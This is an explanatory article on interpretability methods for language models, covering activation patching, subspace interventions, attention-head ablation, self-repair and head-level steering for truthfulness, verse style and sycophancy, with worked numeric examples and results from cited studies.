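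Meng and colleagues set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings and used ten random draws per prompt. On 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, the average probability of the right token fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there, but the peak at the subject was a new finding. Restoring ten adjacent MLP outputs around that peak recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts while the model processes the subject's last token.

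The noise has to be strong, because at one standard deviation it damaged the answer so little that there was hardly anything to restore. Noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings worked, but its effects were smaller than those of the original setting. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, still uses three standard deviations.

An experimenter can also put a corrupted state into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. If two states each carry enough information to produce "Seattle", restoring either one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't change it. If the answer depends on both states together, restoring only one doesn't recover it, and corrupting either one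 is enough to lose it.

### Noise or a matched prompt

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether the map depends on how the prompt is corrupted. They swapped the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", instead of adding noise, so the corrupted run processes ordinary text. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL and restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token.

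The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with the swapped subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with the swapped subject. This bears more directly on the claim about MLPs than on the 8.7-point effect, which came from restoring a whole residual state.

Part of the gap could come from what each method removes. Noise obscures nearly everything about the Eiffel Tower, while swapping in the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous landmark in a European capital. Restoring a state that carries only this shared information can therefore help after noise but not after a swap.

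Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the model's normal workings. They looked for evidence in indirect object identification, the task of continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, attention heads called name movers attend from the last token to a name and copy it. On ordinary prompts, the correct name received 0.58 of their attention on average. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads then attended mainly to "John". When the second "John" was corrupted with noise instead, their attention was split between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

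Restoring the values of the earlier heads that guide the name movers fully recovered the preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't dismiss results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, the swap even gave a sharper peak than noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping prompts where possible and using noise where no suitable prompt has the same number of tokens.

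### Logit difference and normalized recovery

The choice of score can also change the map. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the correct token. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference,

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r')$$

where $r$ is the answer to the clean prompt, such as "Paris", and $r'$ is the answer to the swapped one, such as "Rome". A component that raises the logits of both cities equally has no effect on this difference. Normalized recovery then expresses the patched run's gain as a fraction of what the corruption took away:

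$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the recovery is $(2 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6$. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the corrupted run's logit difference, and 1 means it restored the clean value. Recovery can be below 0 or above 1, and it becomes unstable when the corruption barely changes the logit difference.

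Measuring recovery with probabilities gives a different figure for the same three runs. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" would be 98%, 27% and 88%, and the recovery would be about 0.86. The last two units of logit difference add only about 10 percentage points because the probability is already close to one.

Near zero, this compression can hide harmful components. In Zhang and Nanda's swapped name prompts, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cutoff at −0.027. One head that works against the right answer scored −0.022, so they missed it with probability but detected it with logit difference.

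The choice of score also affects which token seems important. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring MLP outputs over all layers and compared the subject's last token with its middle tokens. Under noise, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones when scored by probability, but only 0.77 times when scored by logit difference. With swapped prompts, the ratio fell from 4.33 to 1.22. The last subject token therefore stands out partly because effects are scored by probability.

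### What replacing a whole state can locate

The table compares three interventions at the second "John" in Dahiya and Blondin's early Pythia 160M model, which wrongly prefers the repeated name "John" to "Mary". Two are the replacements described earlier, with states from a matched prompt and with random vectors, made after each layer from 3 to 5. The other edits the input, changing the second "John" to a third name. The table gives the change in the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".

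| Intervention at the second "John" | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Third name in the text | +0.833 | – |
| States from a matched prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Random vectors of equal length | +0.920 | −4.126 |

The input edit used a separate set of 800 prompts, so small differences between the first row and the others mean little. In the early model, all three interventions help by similar amounts, so the state at the second "John" harms that model's answer. The fully trained model needs this state. Either replacement destroys its strong preference for the right name, taking the average logit difference from +3.790 to about −0.33. Dahiya and Blondin also put random vectors at the first "John", at "Mary" and at the token after the first "John". These effects were often large, but none changed sign during training.

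The state can encode the name, its position, the fact that it is a repetition and much else. Replacing the whole state discards all of this at once, so it can't isolate the cause. Editing the input can't either, because removing the repetition also changes the name. The new name could still have an effect despite the close match between the two replacements, because the score compares only "Mary" and "John" and could miss a rise in the logit of a third name.

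To test whether the model copies the name, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the value vectors that selected attention heads used at the first "John" with those for another name. The heads' contribution then shifted towards the new name, which is evidence about content that replacing the whole state couldn't provide.

### Replacing only a subspace

A researcher who suspects that one direction of the state carries the relevant information can replace the component along that direction and keep the rest. For a direction $v$ of length one, a state $h$ and a state $h'$ from another prompt, the operation is

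$$h \leftarrow h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Take $h = (3, 4, 0, 1)$, $h' = (1, 4, 2, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$. The component along $v$ is 5 for $h$ and 3.8 for $h'$. Replacing the first with the second gives the new state $(3, 4, 0, 1) - 1.2\,v = (2.28, 3.04, 0, 1)$. The last two coordinates don't change. With several perpendicular directions, the experimenter replaces the component along each.

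Researchers often find the directions by training. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the residual stream. DAS swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two prompts, rotates the result back and adjusts the rotation until the swap changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

Replacing other subspaces can serve as a control. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) patches between a model and its version after reinforcement learning, which scored 22 percentage points higher on AIME mathematics competition problems. Replacing an eight-dimensional "think subspace" in the trained model with the original model's values removed 75% of the gain. Replacing a subspace from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, removed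 22%, while replacing a random subspace increased the gain by 3%. The effect therefore depended heavily on which subspace was replaced. The researchers fixed the subspace's dimension and the layers before seeing any AIME result, so they could not have tuned those choices to the outcome.

### A dormant route to the right answer

A subspace replacement can produce the predicted output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

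$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, meaning it is zero for every input. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

If we run the network on $x = 1$ and replace the component along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with its value for $x = 5$, the hidden state goes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would be for $x = 5$. But the patch doesn't change the third unit, which carries the signal. It uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second. Replacing the first two units separately would give $(5, 0, 1)$ and leave the output at 1.

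Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, once in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. They then tested each direction by removing the part that has no direct effect on the relevant later computation. For the MLP, this part can be identified exactly, because the output matrix maps a subspace of at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions to zero. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they removed the part that has no direct effect on three name mover heads.

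| Replaced at layer 8 | Decrease in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its unreadable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its unreadable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A decrease above 100% means that the average preference reverses. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that can't influence anything is removed, but the residual direction doesn't. Replacing the entire MLP activation slightly strengthens the preference for the right answer. DAS could find an effective direction even after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. Makelov and colleagues argue that residual-stream patches are less prone to the problem because every update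 to a position goes into its stream, so no earlier component can bypass the patch there.

### The reply and the remaining disagreement

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. A network's inputs make its activations vary along some directions, and later weights read from some directions. These two sets need not match, so even a faithful direction can have a part that later weights do not read.

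They argue that the test would reject the genuine third unit of the toy network. Removing the unreadable part of $(0, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But the formula above requires rescaling the vector to length one. Patching with the rescaled vector moves the output to 5, and so does patching with the illusory direction after the same treatment. The toy network therefore doesn't show that the test can tell the genuine direction from the illusory one.

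Wu and colleagues raise more practical objections to the experiments. They consider a search failed if the direction it finds changes only 4.2% of answers. They note that the logit difference can halve without changing any answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the logit difference because several components often share a task, so three with effects of about 50% each would together change the answer. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only make the model return one answer. This objection doesn't apply to the results in the table above, which come from test prompts with new names and sentence patterns.

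The two groups agree on the basic measurements. Wu and colleagues' own directions changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether an effect through a normally inactive route reveals something about the model. Such an effect does show what the weights could do, but a successful patch is not enough to show how the model handles ordinary prompts.

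*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned directions with whole-state replacement at the same site and finds that, even in the accepted case, the learned residual direction has a larger effect (140.7%) than the entire state that contains it (123.6%). DAS selects directions for their effect, so training can inflate that effect beyond what the natural change in the state produces. Reporting the whole-state effect alongside the learned one exposes this excess, but it wouldn't catch every dormant route. In the toy network, for example, replacing all three units gives 5, the same result as the illusory direction.

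### Keeping the altered state close to natural ones

A whole state copied from the same layer and position in a matched prompt is the replacement closest to what the model normally produces, because the model produced it when it ran that prompt. Only its combination with the surrounding states is new, and the mismatch is usually smaller when the prompts differ by a single word.

Replacing a subspace is riskier, even when the new value comes from a matched prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* considers coordinates that normally vary together. If ordinary states include $(1, 1)$ and $(5, 5)$ but never a mixture, replacing only the first coordinate can give $(5, 1)$, a state the model has never processed. An average over many prompts can also fall between the states that occur. A random vector of equal length matches the original state only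 in length. Strong noise on the embeddings disturbs every layer above them.

*reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score text, can measure how far an altered state is from ordinary ones. It fits a normal distribution to a component's activations on ordinary inputs, then computes the altered state's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the average relative to the usual variation in each direction. By default it flags distances above 2, which is too low for activations with many dimensions. In a normal distribution with 768 dimensions, a typical state has a distance of about $\sqrt{768}$, or 28. A cutoff based on the distances of held-out ordinary states would be more sensible.

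The library labels a flagged state pernicious if the patch also has a large effect, but a genuine mechanism can have a large effect too. To test such detectors, researchers need cases where they know the true route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates these cases by making a small edit to a pretrained model that adds pathways with no effect on the benchmark prompts. When an intervention succeeds through one of these pathways, the researchers know it used the wrong mechanism and can check whether a detector flags it.

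## Removing one attention head

Removing an attention head is a narrower change than replacing a residual state, which alters everything the state encodes at that position. Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream, so removing one leaves the other heads' vectors in place. If the model then does worse at a task, researchers usually conclude that the head contributes to it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examined this inference in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and found that it can fail because of how the code removes the head.

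### Cutting the head out before the output matrix

Each head's result stays separate until the output matrix $W_O$ mixes it with the others. A hook on the whole attention module receives the output after this mixing. In GPT-2 Small, the concatenated head results and the module's output both have 768 numbers, so code that zeroes the 64 numbers at one head's position runs without an error on either. However, those numbers belong to that head only in the concatenated results.

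Take two heads with results $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 1)$, which concatenate to $(1, 2, 0, 1)$, and the output matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the vector on the left of the matrix (the transpose of the earlier formula), each number multiplies one row:

$$1\,(1,0,0,0) + 2\,(0,1,0,0) + 0\,(0,0,1,0) + 1\,(1,1,0,1) = (2, 3, 0, 1)$$

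The first two terms come from head 1 and add up to $(1, 2, 0, 0)$. The last two come from head 2 and add up to $(1, 1, 0, 1)$.

| Intervention | Attention writes |
|---|---|
| None | $(2, 3, 0, 1)$ |
| Zero head 2's slice before the matrix | $(1, 2, 0, 0)$ |
| Zero the last two coordinates after the matrix | $(2, 3, 0, 0)$ |
| Zero head 1's slice before the matrix | $(1, 1, 0, 1)$ |
| Zero the first two coordinates after the matrix | $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ |

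The wrong method leaves most of head 2's contribution in the residual stream. When applied to head 1, it removes head 1's vector but also part of head 2's.

Huang found the wrong version in existing, unaudited code and compared it with the correct one on all 144 heads. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five again did not overlap.

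In PyTorch, the right tool is a forward pre-hook on the output projection, which changes the projection's input before the multiplication. Huang's tests check that the hook zeroes the requested slice of the input and leaves the rest unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. Checking only that the logits change isn't enough, because the wrong hook changes them too.

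### Selecting heads and testing the selection

Huang had the model continue a repeated sequence. Each prompt consisted of four random common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the right next word was the fourth. Huang generated 200 prompts and split them in half before measuring any head. On the first half, Huang removed each head in turn and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The five heads whose removal caused the largest falls became the candidates. Three were in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11.

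The second half gave a fresh estimate of the five candidates' effects. The measurements used to pick them from the 144 heads would tend to be too high, because selection favours heads whose measured effect happened to be high. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the second half, removing one candidate lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66.

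To test whether removing any five heads would have had as much effect, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five from all 144 heads. Huang also made 1,000 sets by replacing each candidate with a non-candidate from the same layer, because removing a head from the first layers might harm the model on almost any text.

| Heads | Average fall in log-probability | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five candidates | 0.412 | – |
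| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Sets from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set reached the candidates' average. The p-value was therefore $(0 + 1)/(1000 + 1)$, or about 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 draws can give. The averages are over single-head removals, so they don't measure the effect of removing all five heads at once.

The candidates might still matter for text in general and have little to do with copying. Huang also removed them on simple addition problems, which involve no copying of words, and this did about two-thirds as much damage as on copying, a difference of 0.139. Random sets showed a difference at least as large in roughly 8% of draws (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test once, with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result whatever it was. Removing the candidates still affected copying more than either control did,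 but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274).

In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492, and no random set matched it. For GPT-2 Small, the evidence is enough to call these heads important on the copying prompts, but not to call them copying heads. The comparison is also rough, because the model got every addition problem wrong even before any heads were removed.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

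Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that an output of exactly zero never occurred in training. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had found that zero ablation gave noisy results when they searched GPT-2 Small for the heads that solve the task with Mary and John. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They therefore replaced each head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences.

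The choice of reference sentences determines what information remains in the head's averaged output. In the task's sentences, one name always appears twice, so an average over them would still indicate that a name is repeated, which helps the model find the answer. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also took a separate average for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information.

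Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another text. The table shows the results of all three methods for head 2 of the example, assuming the head outputs $(1, 0)$ on half the reference texts and $(0, 1)$ on the other half.

| Ablation | Head 2's result | Attention writes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(0, 1)$ | $(2, 3, 0, 1)$ |
| Zero | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 2, 0, 0)$ |
| Mean | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $(1.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ |
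| Resample | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 2, 1, 0)$ |

Only resampling gives an output that the head produces on some real text; the average lies between the two outputs that occur. But the result of resampling depends on which reference text is drawn, and half of them would have supplied $(0, 1)$ again and changed nothing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 replacement texts for each prompt and found that the effect varied substantially from one replacement to another.

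Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the three methods on one scale. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer, such as a true and a false version of the same statement. For a component whose activation is a single number, the dose of setting it to $v$ is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the two prompts' activations and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the original's. The original value has dose 1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's value −1. If a neuron has the value 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. This overshoots the value for the opposite answer. If the two values are 5 and 4, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −9. Replacing it with an overall mean of 4 gives doses of 0 and −1.

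The average effect of zero or mean ablation therefore combines effects at many doses that the experimenter didn't choose. Because a head's output is a vector, this scale applies to one direction at a time.

### Editing the attention weights

Ablating a head's output removes both its attention pattern and the information it copies from the tokens it attends to. To test the attention pattern alone, researchers can edit the attention weights $a_{ij}$ and leave the value vectors unchanged. For example, they can make the weights equal over all positions the head may attend to. The head then writes the average of the values at those positions in the current text, whereas mean ablation averages the head's output over many texts.

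An experimenter who blocks a head's attention to one token must also choose whether to do so before or after the softmax. Suppose the head's weights on three tokens are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Setting the first token's score to minus infinity before the softmax redirects its attention to the other two tokens, whose weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Setting the first token's weight to zero after the softmax leaves the others at 0.3 and 0.2, which halves the total weight given to the values.

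Wang and colleagues changed attention more naturally. Four earlier heads influence the queries of the name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output. The researchers replaced this influence with the one the same heads have when the model processes a sentence with other names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", which showed that the earlier heads help direct their attention to "Mary".

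A head's attention pattern is weak evidence of its importance unless researchers also test the effect of removing the head. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically without changing the prediction. In other experiments, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights often made little difference.

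### Heads that share keys and values

In GPT-2, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. In a layer with eight query heads and two key-value heads, for example, the first four query heads share the first key-value head. Zeroing that head's values zeroes the output of all four query heads, and changing its keys alters their attention weights.

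Each query head still computes its own weights and its own result, which fills one slice of the vector that enters the output matrix. Zeroing that slice removes exactly one query head, as in GPT-2. The vector in this example has eight slices, and code that divides it by the number of key-value heads would remove four heads at a time. Editing one query head's attention weights also remains possible.

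Editing values requires more care. Some software copies the shared keys and values once for every query head before computing attention. An edit to one of these copies affects a single head, while an edit before the copying affects the whole group. Dahiya and Blondin replaced value vectors in selected Pythia heads. In a grouped model, the same edit would also affect unselected heads if it were made before the copying. If the software caches the edited values during prefill, they continue to affect the whole group while the model generates text.

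### Self-repair

Even a correct ablation can understate what a head does, because later parts of the model can compensate for its absence. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads now supplied the right name. They identified the eight heads with the strongest direct influence on the output after the removal and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these resembled name movers, while the others attended to the names in different ways. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to missing heads.

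McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout. They replaced the output of whole attention layers while the model recalled facts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the predicted token. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that normally lower the predicted token's logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

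*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its vector adds to the correct token's logit if nothing else changes. Self-repair is the actual change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The paper found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

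Part of the repair involves no other head or MLP. Removing a head often shortens the final residual state, and the last Norm then scales up whatever remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the lengths before and after the ablation, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the direct effect. With a logit of 15, a length ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A 2% change in length has repaired more than half the damage. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. They examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation shortened the state on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%, so the choice of operator affects how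 much the model appears to repair.

### New support or weaker opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a backup head opposes another head's signal all along, and opposes it less as soon as that signal weakens, rather than starting to work only when the other head fails. In four models with seven to nine billion parameters, they identified one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's judgement of whether a statement is true. They altered these neurons by several different amounts and measured the contributions of later components.

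Most components' contributions changed roughly in a straight line as the neurons' signal weakened. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would instead stay flat and then rise. Of 81 components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these supported the judgement more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with opposing slopes. The main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task.

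Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the backup heads as dormant in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backups' contribution grew gradually as they removed more name movers, so this result also fits a steady response like the one Ahmad and colleagues measured. "Dormant" is too strong for the backups as a group, since they already contributed 0.57 in the intact model.

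Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divided the repair into parts in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. Some heads lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict, and they lower it less when the signal for that name weakens. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads that retrieve the right name led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression by the suppressing heads supplied 0.32, all other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and the final Norm supplied the rest. The 0.51 includes any component that opposed the name less after the removal, so it doesn't measure new support alone.

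The amount of repair also depends on the model's size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the point where removing heads had taken away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it and ended about 0.05 logits above its original score. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the loss remained. Before removal, suppression came to 1.1 logits in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had much less suppression to release. A head that seems dispensable in a small model may therefore be important in a larger one.

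### When removing a head changes nothing

Accuracy may not change when a head is removed, even if the removal damages the model. GPT-2 Small solved none of Huang's addition problems, so its accuracy could not fall. On the copying task, where its accuracy was 99.5%, it could lose a good deal of confidence without changing an answer. Log-probability can show damage in both cases.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied a small attention-only model that continues number sequences with some corrupted entries. Ablating four, six or all eight heads in one layer left accuracy close to the baseline when averaged over layers, but this average could hide a single layer where ablation reduces accuracy more.

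The next step is to measure the head's direct effect. If this effect is large but removing the head barely changes the output, that suggests self-repair. A head with a small direct effect may still act through later components, as early layers mostly do. To locate the source of a repair, the experimenter can remove the head again while keeping the outputs of later components fixed at their values from the ordinary run. If the damage appears only when a particular head is fixed, that head was compensating for the loss. Fixing all later heads and MLPs, but not the final normalization layer, shows how much of the repair comes from rescaling alone.

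Removing a suspected backup head by itself doesn't show whether it matters. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can give identical results in every single-head measurement on the intact model. They therefore compare a head's effect before and after removing the main heads. In GPT-2 Small, removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

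The same comparison can find backups that nobody has identified yet. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and ranked all remaining heads by how much their effects grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The figure fell to 40%, below chance, when they instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, so the method works only if the experimenter starts by removing the right heads.

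No practical search covers every combination of heads. Wang and colleagues tested whether their proposed set of 26 heads would respond to further removals as the full model does. Random removals gave similar results in both, but a search for the worst case found removals that left the two 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

For a test case, the experimenter should therefore record how much the ablation changed both the head's output and the model's. If mean or resample ablation happened to supply nearly the original values, it hardly altered the head's output. If the head's output changed and the model's did not, the case still has a known answer, but it shows only that the model can do without this head on this prompt. Answering "nothing changed" would then be correct only for the model's output, so the question put to the model has to specify which output is meant.

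## Steering through a chosen set of attention heads

Removing a head shows what the model loses without it. Researchers also change a model's behavior by pushing the outputs of several heads in chosen directions. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach to make models answer questions more truthfully. The main difficulty since then has been choosing the heads.

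### Choosing heads with probes

Li and colleagues took 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They ran each pair through LLaMA-7B, recorded every head's output at the last token, and trained a separate linear probe on each head to classify the answer as true or false. Many probes did no better than chance. The best, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs.

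They kept the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs before the output matrix for every token the model generated:

$$r^k \leftarrow r^k + \alpha\, \sigma_k\, \theta_k$$

The direction $\theta_k$ has length one, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$ is a strength setting shared by all the chosen heads. If $\sigma_k$ is 0.2, then $\alpha = 15$ adds a vector of length 3. The researchers searched over settings and chose 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$. Fifteen standard deviations is far beyond the normal range of a head's output along a direction, so the altered states are unlikely to resemble natural ones.

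A model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative. The table gives this score for LLaMA-7B, using the best $\alpha$ for each row.

| Heads | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% |
| Selected | Random | 31.2% |
| Selected | Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Selected | Average for true answers minus average for false ones | 42.3% |
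| All | – | 35.4% |

The probe's weights give the direction that best separated true answers from false ones in training, but steering along them gained only 4.3 points, compared with 11.8 for the difference between averages. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger steering made LLaMA-7B more truthful partly because the model declined to comment more often.

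### Scoring heads by their effect on a whole response

A probe can find information but can't show whether the model uses it, so *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) chose heads by their causal effect. The method also handles behaviours that no single token reveals, such as writing in verse.

For the verse task, they wrote 50 pairs of prompts that ask the same question, such as "What is truth?", with the instruction to respond either in prose or in verse. The model answered both, in about 128 tokens each. They then ran the prose prompt again, replaced one head's output with its output on the verse prompt, and computed

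$$\mathrm{IE} = \log p(\text{verse response}) - \log p(\text{prose response})$$

Both probabilities come from the altered run. Suppose the two log-probabilities are −200 and −90 without any replacement, a difference of −110. If replacing head A's output changes them to −185 and −95, its score is −90. If replacing head B's output gives −199 and −90, its score is −109, so A ranks higher. The formula doesn't subtract the original −110, but this doesn't affect the ranking because that value is the same for every head.

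Measuring every head this way takes at least one run per head for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the gradient of the score with respect to each head's output by the difference between the head's outputs on the two prompts. A third variant sets each head's output to zero, which needs no verse prompt, but self-repair can distort the results.

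To steer the model, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues computed each selected head's average output on the verse prompts minus its average on the prose prompts. They multiplied this difference by a dose $\alpha$ and added the result at the corresponding positions of a prose prompt. They tried ten doses and twelve proportions of heads, from 1% to 100%. Llama-3.1-70B judged the responses, and a response counted as a success only if it received top marks for the intended change, relevance and fluency. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 82% to 95% of examples, depending on the criterion.

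### Results for verse and sycophancy

A second task concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A user shares a haiku, writes either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku", and asks for a critique. Steering shifts the heads' outputs from their "love" values towards their "hate" values, and succeeds if the model then points out more flaws.

The table gives success rates averaged over all 120 combinations of dose and share of heads. The first three methods use causal effects, and the other two are baselines.

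| Task and model | Replacing heads | Gradient estimate | Zeroing heads | Probe accuracy | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse, Qwen1.5-14B | 28% | 30% | 36% | 17% | 17% |
| Verse, OLMo-2-13B | 34% | 36% | 20% | 12% | 11% |
| Verse, SOLAR-10.7B | 46% | 46% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen1.5-14B | 78% | 80% | 79% | 66% | 64% |
| Sycophancy, OLMo-2-13B | 70% | 69% | 58% | 64% | 53% |
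| Sycophancy, SOLAR-10.7B | 79% | 78% | 70% | 71% | 60% |

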